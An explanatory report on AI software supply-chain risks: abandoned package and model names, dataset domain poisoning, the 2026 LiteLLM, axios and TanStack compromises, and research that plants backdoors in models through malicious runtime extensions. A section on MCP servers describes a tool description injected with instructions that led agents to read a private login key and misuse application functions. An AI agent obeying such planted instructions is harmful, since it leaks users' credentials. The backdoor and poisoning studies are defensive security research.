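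The shares range from 15% of the publisher names in a Java registry to about 0.05% of the add-on skills for AI agents, partly because the researchers counted different things.

### Java packages tied to domains

Maven Central is a public registry of Java components. Most publishers there use a namespace made by reversing a domain name, so whoever controls example.com can publish packages under com.example. The publisher proves control of the domain once, by adding a DNS record, and nobody checks again.

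Thottungal Valapu and colleagues examined 31,853 of these namespaces and found that 4,842 (15.2%) still existed after the registration of their domains had ended. They had been in that state for a median of 3.5 years. Most of the domains had expired around an anniversary of their registration.

No public record lists a domain's past owners, so the team reconstructed each registration from three sources. Registry records show when the current registration began. Daily lists of active domains, which go back to 2021, show when a domain disappeared and came back, and the team's own daily lookups filled some of the gaps. The team treated an absence of 80 days or more as a lapse, because the usual stages of expiry take about that long. It then checked whether the registration in force on the date of each namespace's first package had since ended.

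This method probably misses some of the same cases as Infoblox's count of re-registered domains, such as domains sold without their registration lapsing and many domains with country-code endings.

The team could date the lapse for 4,053 of the abandoned namespaces. Somebody published new versions in 547 of these after the lapse, and in 214 after the domain was re-registered.

A hijack would show up among those 214 namespaces, but a new registration followed by a new release doesn't prove one. The right to publish belongs to the holder of a Maven Central account, who keeps it when the domain lapses. Suppose a programmer lets example.com expire but keeps maintaining her library, and a restaurant then buys the domain. Her next release puts the namespace among the 214 without any attack. Such cases seem common, because in 257 of the 547 namespaces nobody had registered the domain again, so no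 new owner could have been responsible. A former owner may also have bought the domain back after a long gap.

Thottungal Valapu and colleagues have not yet compared the signing keys and contents of successive versions, which they say is necessary to confirm an attack. Maven Central's staff manually review a new domain owner's request to claim an existing namespace, and nobody has publicly tested whether a determined attacker would get past them. Sonatype, which runs the registry, said in January 2024 that it had disabled accounts linked to expired domains, but the study found new releases in abandoned namespaces as recently as 2026.

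Maven Central doesn't let publishers alter a released version, so an intruder could add new versions but not change old ones. The danger is therefore to projects that automatically take the newest version.

The study also covers web certificates, for which the corresponding share was only about 2.7% of newly registered domains. Certificates expire, most of them after 90 days, so the problem resolves without intervention. Even so, about 7,300 certificates were still in use on a server after someone else had registered the domain, half of them for at least 49 days.

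### Lapsed names behind iOS, Go and npm packages

In *Supply Chain Insecurity*, Schmidt, Gegenhuber and colleagues (2026) looked for abandoned names behind the 99,261 libraries in CocoaPods, a registry of components for iPhone and Mac apps. CocoaPods has little to do with AI, but they used it to test how well GitHub protects old names, and much AI software is on GitHub too.

CocoaPods emails library owners a login link instead of using passwords, so whoever controls an owner's email domain can log in. Of the owners' 8,243 email domains, 107 (1.3%) were available to buy, and their former holders owned 213 libraries. An intruder could also remove a library's other owners before publishing a new version, so that they would not be notified of it.

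CocoaPods links to libraries on GitHub or on their authors' own websites instead of storing copies. Of 1,969 website domains, 83 (4.2%) were available, and of 83,632 GitHub repositories, 5,056 (6.0%) had an abandoned address.

GitHub permanently retires some popular repository addresses, so not every abandoned one can be taken over. To check, the researchers registered the old account names by hand and typed in the repository names, which shows whether GitHub has retired the address. They didn't create the repositories, so any redirects kept working. They tested 236 repositories with at least 100 stars and could have claimed 186 of them, or 79%. Less popular repositories are less likely to have reached GitHub's threshold for retirement, so most of the untested addresses can probably be claimed too.

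Of 9,212 iPhone apps in the study, 162 (1.8%) contained a library that an attacker could have taken over in one of these ways. Three of the apps had more than 100 million installations each, judging by their Android versions. An attacker's code would have reached an app's users only after the developer downloaded the library afresh or updated it, and then released a new version of the app. The researchers tested the GitHub takeover only on their own accounts and libraries, because claiming a real address would have permanently broken its redirect.

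CocoaPods planned to stop accepting new versions in December 2026. That would prevent attackers from publishing malicious versions through hijacked email accounts, but existing entries would presumably still point to the same GitHub addresses.

Schmidt and colleagues ran a smaller scan of components for the Go programming language that popular GitHub projects use. Of the 4,520 GitHub accounts behind these components, 30 were available, and seven of those had repository names that GitHub hadn't retired. One of 219 domains was also available, and two projects of Kubernetes, a system for managing clusters of machines, depended on it. The researchers suspect that Go's download system weakens GitHub's protection because it serves stored copies, so GitHub records fewer downloads and may never retire a widely used name. Their figures are inconclusive, since GitHub had blocked a much larger share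 of the old names here than in the CocoaPods test, perhaps because this sample came from more popular projects.

The best-known count for npm is from 2022, when *What are Weak Links in the npm Supply Chain?* (Zahan and others) found 2,818 maintainer email addresses associated with expired domains, according to Schmidt and colleagues. Buying one of these domains doesn't always give access to the account, because some maintainers use a separate login device. But npm sends its second login code by email by default, so the domain's new owner would receive it. Schmidt and colleagues also looked up the npm packages they found in 808 iPhone apps, and none belonged to an account with an abandoned email domain. That sample had only 671 package names, too few to show that the problem has gone away, and a lapsed email domain is the suspected route in the 2026 node-ipc attack.

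### Deleted authors on Hugging Face

If a model's author deletes their Hugging Face account, someone else can register the account name and upload a different model at the old address.

Saraf and Balassiano (2025), in *Model Namespace Reuse*, an investigation for the security company Palo Alto Networks, explain why users may not notice when an attacker takes over an abandoned name. If an author deletes an account, the model disappears too, and scripts that load it fail. But if one company buys another, moves its models to a new account and then deletes the old one, Hugging Face redirects requests from the old address to the new one. The scripts continue to work, so nobody has a reason to change them. If an attacker then registers the old name and uploads a model there, it takes precedence over the redirect, and the scripts load the attacker's model without interruption. Old GitHub usernames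 carry the same risk.

Saraf and Balassiano tested the problem on two cloud platforms, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, whose catalogues let customers deploy models, including many from Hugging Face. In each catalogue, they found several models whose authors' accounts no longer existed on Hugging Face. The ones in Google's catalogue still had a green mark, which meant Google had verified that they could be deployed.

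For each platform, they registered one of the lapsed author names and uploaded a model containing code that would open a connection back to them. When the platform deployed the model, the code ran and gave them access to the environment running it. On Vertex AI, this environment was a container with limited reach. On Azure, they obtained the environment's permissions, which an attacker could have used as a first foothold in a customer's cloud account. They removed the code after each test.

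These tests are stronger evidence than a count of available names because they covered the attack from registering a name to running code. They don't show that any customer deployed a replaced model, and Saraf and Balassiano don't report a case of real attackers using the method.

Google learned of the problem in February 2025. It now scans its catalogue daily for models whose authors have disappeared and blocks their deployment. The scan may miss a name that an attacker registers within hours of its deletion, because the author would still appear to exist. Saraf and Balassiano wrote in September 2025 that the risk remained and reported no comparable change by Microsoft or Hugging Face.

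They also found thousands of open-source GitHub projects that referred to models under author names that were available to register. Some of the projects were well known, and some of the references were in default settings, where a user might never see them. The article doesn't give the number of projects searched, so readers can't calculate what share had such references. It also doesn't give the number of references pinned to an exact commit, which a replacement model would not contain.

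### Expired domains in image datasets

Image datasets such as LAION's list web addresses instead of storing the pictures, so whoever buys an expired domain can put different images at the same addresses.

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, calculated what this would cost an attacker. They estimated that in 2022, $60 would have bought enough expired domains to control 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or in COYO-700M, a similar dataset. For LAION-400M, with about 400 million images, that is

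400,000,000 × 0.0001 = 40,000 images, or $60 / 40,000 = 0.15 cents per image.

The price is so low because the cost of a domain doesn't depend on how many of the listed images it used to host. If domains cost $10 each, $60 buys six, and each would need to have hosted about 6,700 of the images. An attacker would choose the expired domains that had hosted the most images per dollar.

The researchers chose 0.01% because earlier experiments had suggested that altering such a small part of the training data could make a model misclassify chosen images. They bought some expired domains to see whether people were still downloading the datasets, but didn't send anyone altered images. They also looked for signs of an earlier attack in CC-3M, an older and smaller dataset, and found none.

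This kind of takeover delivers altered training data, not malware. An image doesn't normally run code on the machine that downloads it, so the attacker can't steal credentials this way. At most, the attacker may influence the finished model if the altered images get through any filtering. Teams that downloaded the dataset before the domain changed hands are unaffected.

A dataset's publisher can include a hash of each image so that users can reject any file that has changed. But websites often resize or recompress their images for ordinary reasons, and the hash check rejects those too. Users therefore lose some harmless data with every download, and more as the dataset ages.

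### Agent skills and tool servers

An agent skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an AI agent such as Claude Code can use for a particular kind of task. Online marketplaces help users find skills, but many don't store the files. When a user installs a skill listed on Skills.sh or SkillsDirectory, for example, the installation tool downloads it from the author's GitHub repository.

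In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) collected 238,180 different skills from three marketplaces and GitHub. They found that 121 (about 0.05%) came from seven repositories whose old addresses an attacker could have claimed. They used the same harmless test as the CocoaPods study and have kept the account names so that nobody else can register them.

The real number is probably higher, because the researchers had to register each account by hand and so checked only repositories with at least five stars. Skills are also very new, and most authors have had little time to rename or delete their accounts. The share of abandoned names at Maven Central reached 15% only after about 20 years. The marketplaces also still listed 21,800 skills that were no longer in the repositories.

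Few people used the exposed skills. Those listed on Skills.sh had a median of 25 downloads, and the most popular had 2,032. A malicious skill could still do considerable damage on those machines, because an agent may follow the skill's written instructions even if it contains no script. Holzbauer and colleagues advised the marketplaces to distribute the files themselves, as a third marketplace, ClawHub, already does.

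AI agents also use tool servers, programs that give them access to services such as email or databases through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). In *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, Li and Gao (2025) collected listings of 67,057 servers from six registries in June and July 2025. Four of the registries, with 52,539 listings in total, only link to the servers' files. Nearly all of those files are on GitHub.

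In these four registries, Li and Gao found 212 servers whose authors had deleted their GitHub accounts, which let others register the names. Another 304 belonged to authors who had changed their usernames and left a redirect. Together they make up about 1% of the listings. This may be an overestimate because a server can appear in more than one registry, and because the researchers checked only whether the deleted accounts still existed, not whether GitHub had retired the repository names.

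A hijacked tool server can do harm even without malicious code. The agent reads a description of each tool to decide how to use it, and a false description can contain instructions. Li and Gao wrote one that told the agent to read a private login key and pass it to the tool. They tried such descriptions five times in each of ten combinations of application and language model. In seven combinations, the agent every time misused the application's own functions, such as reading files. Newer versions have since replaced the models they tested (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro), so the success rates may be different now.

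### Names that nobody had registered

An attacker can also register a name that software refers to but nobody has ever registered. Companies often give internal libraries names that don't exist in public registries, and a badly configured build system may look for them there. Schmidt and colleagues found such names in published iPhone apps. They uploaded harmless libraries to CocoaPods under some of the names used by companies that permitted security tests. Machines at nine companies, including Microsoft, installed the libraries and ran their code. About a month after the tests began, someone else uploaded similar libraries and, when asked, said they wanted to earn bug bounties.

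AI code editors had a similar gap. Cursor, Windsurf and Google's Antigravity are all based on Visual Studio Code, but Microsoft's licence doesn't allow them to use its extension store, so they use Open VSX, a public registry run by the Eclipse Foundation. *Open VSX Registry surpasses 300 million monthly downloads* (Loungou, 2026) reports that the registry has more than 10,000 extensions. Many extensions in Microsoft's store have never appeared on Open VSX, so anyone could take their names there.

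The editors had also inherited Microsoft's list of recommended extensions. The Hacker News (2026) explains that some recommendations appear when a user opens a certain type of file, and others when a certain program is installed on the computer. The security company Koi found that some of the recommended extensions didn't exist on Open VSX. According to its report, *A single inherited config file put millions of developers at risk*, Koi registered six of the names and uploaded clearly labelled empty placeholders. More than 1,000 developers installed them despite the labels.

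Cursor fixed the problem within about a week of Koi's report in November 2025. Google twice closed the report without a fix, then accepted it and finished its repairs on 1 January 2026. Windsurf never replied. Koi and the Eclipse Foundation then checked the remaining names on the editors' lists.

This didn't protect the many extensions that the editors don't recommend. Someone who switches from Visual Studio Code to one of these editors can import their extensions with one click. Pluto Security, which sells protection for developers' computers, found that the editors it tested download whatever Open VSX offers under the same name instead of copying the files already on the machine. Cursor and Windsurf did so without a warning, and imported extensions update themselves by default.

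To test this, the company registered the name of a real extension, which had about 115,000 installations in Microsoft's store, and uploaded a harmless substitute. Cursor imported the substitute, which was downloaded 288 times within six days. Pluto Security counts each download as a developer's machine, but some could have come from automated scanners or mirrors, as most of the extra ctx downloads on PyPI did.

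It then found that someone else had already taken 150 such names. The uploads began on 29 June 2026 and came from newly created GitHub accounts, roughly one per extension. Many had false download counts, some above a million. Some were exact copies of the originals. In many others, someone had changed a setting so that the extension ran whenever the editor started. The names included extensions for Ollama, Claude and DeepSeek, so some of the likely users work with AI models.

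None of the 150 contained malicious code. Pluto Security thinks the publishers were waiting to send it in a later update. Based on their methods, it links them to an earlier campaign on Open VSX that did contain tracking code. The false download counts make an innocent explanation hard to believe, but nobody knows who the publishers were or what they planned. The often-quoted figure of 46 million installations refers to the originals in Microsoft's store, and the number of people who received the copies is unknown. Open VSX has removed the copies, but at the time of the report Pluto Security was still waiting for answers from the editors' makers.

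### The scans compared

The last column covers only the channel in that row. The ctx case on PyPI remains the clearest example of a confirmed takeover through a lapsed email domain.

| Channel | Share abandoned | Takeover demonstrated | Attackers seen using it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maven Central namespaces | 15.2% | No | Unclear; 214 had new releases after the domain's re-registration |
| CocoaPods owners' email domains | 1.3% | No real account taken over | No known case |
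| CocoaPods libraries' GitHub addresses | 6.0%, not all confirmed as open | Yes, on the researchers' own accounts | No known case |
| npm maintainers' email domains | 2,818 addresses on expired domains in 2022; no share given | Not in the 2022 count | Suspected in the node-ipc attack |
| Hugging Face author names | No share given; thousands of projects refer to available names | Yes, on Google's and Microsoft's platforms | No known case |
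| Domains in image datasets | At least 0.01% of images, for $60 | Researchers bought domains but altered no images | None found in CC-3M |
| MCP tool servers | About 1% of listings on four registries | No | No known case |
| Agent skills | 0.05%, counting only repositories with five or more stars | Names confirmed as available, but no skill replaced | No known case |
| Extensions for AI code editors | No share given; most names never registered, not abandoned | Yes, with harmless substitutes | Probably; 150 names taken, with no malicious code found |

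## Malicious updates in AI development tools

Researchers have found several ways to reach AI developers through abandoned names, but most have no known victims. The actual attacks came mainly through software that was still maintained. In 2026, attackers twice published malware through LiteLLM, a library for calling many AI models. Other attackers hijacked two widely used JavaScript projects, axios and TanStack, and both times the malware ran on machines at OpenAI.

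### Two cases before 2026

In December 2022, somebody attacked users of the nightly build of PyTorch, a leading library for training neural networks. A nightly build is an unfinished version published daily for testers. PyTorch's build needed a component called torchtriton, which the project kept on its own server. The attacker registered the unclaimed name on PyPI, and the installation tool installed PyPI's copy instead of PyTorch's. When imported, the false package collected environment variables, login keys and up to 1,000 files from the user's home folder, and sent them out disguised as DNS lookups. It had over 2,300 downloads. PyTorch's maintainers warned everyone who had installed the Linux nightly build between 25 and 30 December. The person responsible claimed to be a researcher, as Aydin had in the ctx case.

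Two years later, an attacker hijacked Ultralytics, a popular library for detecting objects in images. The attacker proposed changes to the project on GitHub from branches whose names contained commands, and an automated job ran those commands. This let the attacker plant files in a cache that the release job later used. The first malicious version, 8.3.41, stayed on PyPI for about 12 hours. The maintainers replaced it with 8.3.42 before they had found the cause, and the new version contained the same malware. Two days later, the attacker published 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 with an old PyPI key that the project had not revoked. The malware mined cryptocurrency on victims' machines. Attacks in 2026 again used poisoned caches and unrevoked keys.

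### LiteLLM in March 2026

Many organisations run LiteLLM as a gateway that stores their access keys for several companies' models, so one break-in can expose a lot of keys.

The attackers probably got in through Trivy, a tool that scans software for known security flaws. LiteLLM's build pipeline automatically ran the latest version of Trivy. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, explain in *Security Townhall Updates* that all the pipeline's steps shared one environment, which held permanent keys for publishing to PyPI and the container registries. So once somebody compromised Trivy, the malicious scanner could read keys that a scanner does not need.

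The attackers used the stolen keys to bypass the pipeline and upload two versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI on 24 March. The source code on GitHub stayed clean. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), version 1.82.7 had malicious code in the file that runs the gateway. Version 1.82.8 had the same code plus a small file, litellm_init.pth.

The extra file made the second version, 1.82.8, much more dangerous. When Python starts, it reads the .pth files in its packages folder and runs any line in them that begins with "import". If a researcher installs this version of LiteLLM to compare a few commercial models and starts a training run in the same Python environment the next day, the malware runs with the training run's access, even though the training script never mentions LiteLLM.

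The malware looked for environment variables, login keys, cloud credentials, database passwords and the tokens that control Kubernetes clusters. It encrypted what it found and sent it to an address under litellm.cloud, a domain that LiteLLM doesn't own. FutureSearch, the company that first reported the malware to PyPI, found that it could also spread to Kubernetes clusters (*litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)*, 2026). When people discussed the attack on GitHub, hundreds of bots flooded the thread and someone used the owner's account to close it. FutureSearch took this as a sign that the attackers controlled that account too.

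LiteLLM reports that the malicious packages were on PyPI for about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC. According to at least one official alert, they were not quarantined until 13:38, about three hours after the upload. LiteLLM advises anyone who installed or upgraded the package before 16:00 to check whether they were affected, and this longer period is the safer one to use. LiteLLM does not give a download count.

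Many of the people at risk hadn't chosen to install LiteLLM. Some agent frameworks and tool servers depend on it, and installing one of them may also fetch the newest LiteLLM. Users of LiteLLM's official container image were safe because the image pinned its dependencies.

### LiteLLM in October 2026

The October attack began with a mistake on May 27, when somebody at LiteLLM put a configuration file in a public GitHub repository. The file contained the master key to an internal system for running AI agents. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) says that staff quickly noticed the mistake, overwrote the file and listed the exposed keys for revocation. They never revoked the master key, which kept working for another four and a half months.

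On 10 October an attacker used it. The agent system held a GitHub login token so that it could propose changes to LiteLLM's code. The token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and had unrestricted permissions. GitHub also treats such a token as having already passed two-factor authentication, so the attacker didn't need a second code.

The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) gives the rest of the sequence, with times in UTC:

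- **10 October, 22:11.** The attacker added automated jobs to temporary branches of two repositories. The jobs sent out the login tokens of two engineers, and the attacker then deleted the record of them.
- **21 October, 10:08 to 11:08.** The attacker switched off the protections on the release system and pointed it at a lookalike repository, "Berri-AI/litellm" instead of "BerriAI/litellm".
- **11:39.** The pipeline published version 1.107.0 on PyPI, and container images followed at 11:46.
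- **12:06.** Lidor Machluf, a researcher at the security company Upwind, reported the attack.
- **13:23.** PyPI quarantined the version.
- **14:20.** LiteLLM finished removing or replacing the container images.

The malware was on PyPI for an hour and 44 minutes, and in the container registries for up to two and a half hours. According to Wang, the LiteLLM team learned of it shortly before 13:00, nearly an hour after Machluf's report.

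A release normally needed approval from an account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. That same week, the company had relaxed this rule to publish fixes faster, so any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker used one stolen token to start a release and another to approve it. Relaxing the rule probably made little difference, since Wang concedes that the owner's token would have let the attacker remove the original rule anyway. The later analysis shows that the organisation owner could change all the security controls the attacker had to get past, so they weren't very independent, though LiteLLM had called them independent in its first report on the day.

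*Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that the security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. That averages roughly 470 a minute over the time on PyPI. Mirrors and other automated systems also download packages, as in the ctx case, so the total isn't a count of victims.

The Hacker News' *LiteLLM Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Delivering Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (2026) describes the malware's two parts. The first collected cloud tokens, private keys, browser data and the login files of AI development tools. If it found a LiteLLM gateway on the machine, it also took the stored credentials and model settings. The second, a backdoor, checked a text file on GitHub every hour for the name of a server, then downloaded and ran whatever Python code that server provided.

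Within about four and a half hours of the upload, somebody was testing stolen Amazon cloud logins to see which AI models each account could use. Martin reports that Wiz thinks this fits "LLMjacking", in which criminals run AI services on other people's accounts and leave them with the bill. Wang found that the attacker had also searched inside LiteLLM, mainly for keys to AI model services.

### How closely the two attacks were connected

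To users, the October attack looked much like the one in March. Both versions of the malware used a .pth file to start whenever Python did, stole similar credentials and sent them to a domain with LiteLLM's name in it (litellm.dev the second time). But the March attackers stole the publishing keys and bypassed LiteLLM's pipeline, while the October attacker took over the pipeline and used it to publish the malware.

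There's little evidence that the same people carried out the March and October attacks. Investigators link the March attack to TeamPCP, the group that spent the spring stealing credentials through compromised packages, and Australian police have since charged two alleged members. Nobody has identified the October attacker. The key that started the October attack became public two months after the March attack, so the attacker didn't need anything left over from March. Both attacks used .pth files, but this is weak evidence of a link because these files are an ordinary feature of Python, and security companies had published detailed descriptions of the March malware that anyone could copy.

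A simpler explanation is that LiteLLM remained an attractive target and still kept powerful, long-lived credentials where they weren't needed. After March, the company separated the steps of its pipeline, pinned its build tools and began to replace permanent publishing keys with temporary ones. But the agent system was an experiment outside that pipeline, and it held a token that could override everything in the pipeline.

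LiteLLM had also begun signing its container images after March so that users could detect a forged release. This didn't help in October because, according to LiteLLM, its own release pipeline "built, signed and published" the malware. LiteLLM replaced the signing key two days later, and since mid-November it has signed releases without a stored key. Pinning had protected users of the official image in March, and it would still have protected those who had pinned an older version in October. Anyone who followed a moving label such as "latest" could have received the malicious image.

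### axios and OpenAI's signing workflow

JavaScript programs use axios to exchange data with web servers, and tens of thousands of other packages depend on it. After taking over the maintainer's account, attackers published versions 1.14.1 and 0.30.4. Both contained a new dependency, plain-crypto-js, which installed a backdoor on Windows, Mac and Linux machines. The attack wasn't aimed at AI companies in particular. Vanderlee and Carrera report that Google helped affected customers in at least 13 countries and 15 industries.

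An automated job for signing OpenAI's Mac applications downloaded and ran the malicious version 1.14.1 while it had access to a signing certificate and notarisation material, according to The Hacker News (2026). Notarisation is Apple's check on an application, and macOS by default blocks downloaded programs that lack it. The certificate covered ChatGPT's desktop application, the coding tools Codex and Codex CLI, and the browser Atlas.

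With both, a thief could have made malware that passed signature checks and that a Mac would accept as OpenAI's. The thief would still have needed a way to deliver it, such as a fake download page or control of the update server.

OpenAI says in *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) that it found no evidence that anyone had accessed user data or altered its software. It replaced the certificate as a precaution and gave Mac users until 8 May to update.

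### How the TanStack malware got valid provenance records

Three days after that deadline, attackers hijacked TanStack, a collection of components for building web applications. Between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC on 11 May, they published two malicious versions of each of 42 packages. One of these packages, @tanstack/react-router, has about 12.7 million downloads a week. TanStack's *Postmortem* states that nobody stole any npm tokens. Strobes Security's *The TanStack npm Supply Chain Attack That Hit 170 Packages* (2026) adds that everyone on the team used two-factor authentication and that the malicious packages still passed the provenance checks.

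TanStack didn't keep a permanent npm key that an attacker could steal. It used trusted publishing, in which npm accepts releases from one particular automated job on GitHub. When the job runs, GitHub gives it a token that is valid for a short time and proves which job it is. The attackers combined three known weaknesses to get one of these tokens, as Tenable's *CVE-2026-45321* and InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) describe:

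1. TanStack had a job that ran whenever an outsider proposed a change to its code. A setting called pull_request_target gave this job the rights of the main project, although it was handling a stranger's code.
2. The attackers' code used those rights to put altered files into a cache. GitHub jobs use such caches to avoid downloading the same files every time.
3. The real release job later loaded the altered files, so the attackers' code was now running inside it. The code read the short-lived token from the machine's memory and used it to publish to npm.

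The malicious packages' provenance records correctly named TanStack's repository and release job. The token belonged to that job, and nobody had changed the job's instructions. The records omitted the altered cache. A user who checked them would have learned that the file came from TanStack's pipeline, but not whether it matched TanStack's source code.

Ultralytics had suffered the same kind of cache attack 17 months earlier. LiteLLM had announced a move to trusted publishing after its March attack. Trusted publishing would have removed the permanent keys that Trivy exposed, but malware inside the release job can still steal a temporary key while it is valid.

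The malware also spread by itself, stealing credentials from the machines that installed it and using them to publish infected versions of other people's packages. In *Mini Shai-Hulud May 11 Wave (CVE-2026-45321)*, NewMaxx (2026) counts at least 169 packages affected within a day and attributes the attack to TeamPCP. Revoking a stolen token is the usual first step, but NewMaxx and Strobes Security warn that it could trigger a destructive part of the malware, so victims who did this could have lost their files.

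Two of the affected packages on PyPI belonged to AI companies. Version 2.4.6 of mistralai, the official Python library of the French AI company Mistral, contained malware that ran whenever a program imported the library. The other was guardrails-ai, a library for checking what language models produce. TeamPCP had also compromised Lightning, a library for training models, in an earlier attack.

### Two staff devices at OpenAI

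The TanStack malware infected two OpenAI employees' computers. In *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), the company says the malware reached a limited number of internal source code repositories that those employees could open. The attackers took "limited credential material" from the repositories and, OpenAI says, no other information or code.

The same repositories contained the signing certificates for OpenAI's applications on Windows, macOS, iOS and Android. OpenAI replaced all of them and blocked new notarisation with the old certificates. It found no malware signed with them. It left the old Mac certificate valid until 12 June because revoking it sooner could have stopped users from installing genuine copies or opening them for the first time. Mac users therefore had to update a second time within about five weeks.

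After the axios attack, OpenAI had started introducing a setting that makes its package managers wait before accepting a new version. OpenAI says the setting would have blocked the malicious TanStack packages, which were minutes or hours old, but these two computers did not have it yet.

Two incidents in two months show that malware in ordinary web components can reach the signing keys of a leading AI company. OpenAI found no evidence that intellectual property was compromised, and its statement doesn't describe any access to models or training systems. Sharma, in *The OpenAI-TanStack incident shows why EU AI Act deployers need supplier-incident evidence*, cautions that a company can only report what its logs recorded and its investigators saw. OpenAI hired an outside forensics firm, which makes its statement more credible, but it hasn't published the firm's findings.

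Some consequences of the TanStack attack took months to emerge. In September, the security company CrowdSec disclosed that someone had used a GitHub token linked to the attack to copy about 170 of the company's private repositories through a former employee's account (The Hacker News' *CrowdSec Says TanStack npm Attack Led to Copy of 170 Private GitHub* (2026)). The method also remained in use. Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) describes ten malicious versions of another JavaScript tool in August, all with valid provenance records.

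### Where the attacks began and what they took

| Case | How the attackers got in | How long the malware was available | Known reach | What it did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| torchtriton, December 2022 | Unregistered name on PyPI | About five days | Over 2,300 downloads | Copied files and login keys |
| Ultralytics, December 2024 | Build cache, then an unrevoked PyPI key | About 12 hours for the first version | Users of four versions | Mined cryptocurrency |
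| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Trivy, inside the build pipeline | About 40 minutes, according to LiteLLM | No count from LiteLLM | Stole credentials |
| axios, March 2026 | Maintainer's account | Under three hours | Google's customers in at least 13 countries; OpenAI's signing job | Installed a backdoor |
| TanStack, May 2026 | Build cache and a temporary token | All versions published within six minutes | At least 169 packages; two OpenAI computers | Stole credentials and spread |
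| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Unrevoked master key, then GitHub tokens | 1 hour 44 minutes on PyPI | About 49,000 downloads | Stole credentials and installed a backdoor |

None of these six attacks began with an abandoned update server. This finding is fairly secure because the projects traced how the attackers got in, although the LiteLLM project still describes the Trivy route as its current understanding. The closest case is torchtriton, in which the attacker registered a package name that existing software already tried to download. PyTorch had never owned that name on PyPI, so it hadn't abandoned it. The node-ipc attack, whose malware also looked for AI tools' credentials, may have started with an expired email domain. If so, the attacker used an abandoned domain to get into an account on a working registry.

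LiteLLM left behind a key in May. Like an abandoned domain, the key still gave access after its owner had stopped thinking about it. The remedy is easier for a key, though, because LiteLLM could have revoked it at any time, whereas a publisher that loses a domain can't remove the old address from copies of its software already installed.

No published account of these attacks describes a change to model weights, training data or evaluation results. The attackers wanted credentials, computing power or money, probably because credentials from almost any victim are useful and easy to sell or use the same day. To alter a model, an attacker would have to find out which machine trains it and how, and would need a reason to do that instead of stealing credentials.

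### What the reports could have missed

Malicious public packages provide good evidence of what the malware was built to do. Four security companies published analyses of LiteLLM 1.107.0 on the day it appeared. If the package had contained a routine to find and change weight files, at least one of the companies would probably have noticed.

The analyses can't show what the attackers did afterwards. The October backdoor was designed to run code that wasn't in the package, and by the time analysts looked, the GitHub page that was supposed to direct it returned an error. An attacker could also have served different code to different victims, as the Notepad++ attackers did. The axios malware also installed a backdoor, so the same uncertainty applies.

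Stolen credentials are harder still to trace. Suppose the March malware took a cloud key that could write to a company's store of training data. Weeks later, somebody could use that key to replace some files without any malware on the company's machines. The change would look like the work of an authorised user. The company could detect it only from its own access logs, and only if somebody compared the files with an earlier copy. TeamPCP tried to move beyond the first infected machine into victims' wider networks.

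Victims also have reasons to stay quiet. When Martin reported on the October attack five days later, no affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach. Yet if just one download in a hundred had reached a machine with useful credentials, about 490 machines would have leaked them. CrowdSec's disclosure came four months after the TanStack attack and concerned copied source code, which is easier to recognise in a log than a slightly altered dataset.

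## Experiments on malicious code inside machine-learning software

The LiteLLM and TanStack malware stole credentials, which it could have done on almost any developer's machine. Several research groups have since built malicious code that is useful only on machines that train or run AI models. Some of it plants a backdoor in a model, and some controls which pictures a model generates. The researchers ran this code on their own systems, so their results show what a hijacked update could do once installed, but they don't measure how likely such an update is to reach a machine.

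### A malicious extension to the software that runs models

A runtime is the software that carries out a model's calculations on a particular chip. Chip makers and other third parties supply extensions that make it faster. These extensions work directly on the numbers in memory, including the model's weights. In *(A)iSpy*, Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) built a malicious extension of this kind.

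The experiments assume that the victim has installed the extension, perhaps from PyPI because it promised faster training. The extension has an ordinary user's rights and opens no network connections, since company monitoring might detect them. For the two main attacks, the extension also shares a secret in advance with an outsider, who can add a picture to public training data, download the finished model or send it questions.

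The first attack plants a backdoor in an image classifier. The classifier works normally until a picture contains a certain mark, such as a small white square, and then gives the answer the attacker chose. Attackers usually have to alter 5% to 10% of the training pictures to achieve this, but attackers who contribute to public datasets typically control less than 0.1%. The extension compensates for this smaller share. It detects a faint signal that the attacker has hidden in a poisoned picture, shows the model that picture repeatedly, and multiplies the picture's effect on the weights by five.

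With a single poisoned picture in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the white square worked 0.3% of the time without the extension and 97.2% of the time with it. On ImageNet, a much larger set, the rate rose from 0.1% to 92.9%. The paper's results don't support the claim in its introduction of over 97% on all three datasets. Its arithmetic also looks wrong. It gives one picture as 0.02% of the training data, which a thousandfold amplification would raise to 20%. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures, so one is 0.002%, and the same amplification would raise it to 2%. This doesn't affect the success rates, which were measured separately.

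Two filters that look for poisoned training data found at least 90% of the poisoned CIFAR pictures when these made up 2.5% of the set, but missed the poisoned picture when there was only one. The attack is easier to detect in the finished model. Rahaman and colleagues acknowledge that their extension doesn't hide a crude backdoor like the white square from tools that inspect models. Other researchers had designed the backdoor that did pass those tools to evade them.

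The second attack leaks the training recipe, the settings such as learning rate and batch size that a company may have used weeks of computing time to find. The extension and the attacker use the same list of possible values, fixed beforehand. Encoding one of the 37 possible learning rates takes six bits, and four other settings take two bits each, so the recipe fits into 14 bits. The extension hides each bit in tiny changes to 1,024 weights. The researchers recovered the recipe without error in all 57 runs, on five language models with up to 7 billion parameters.

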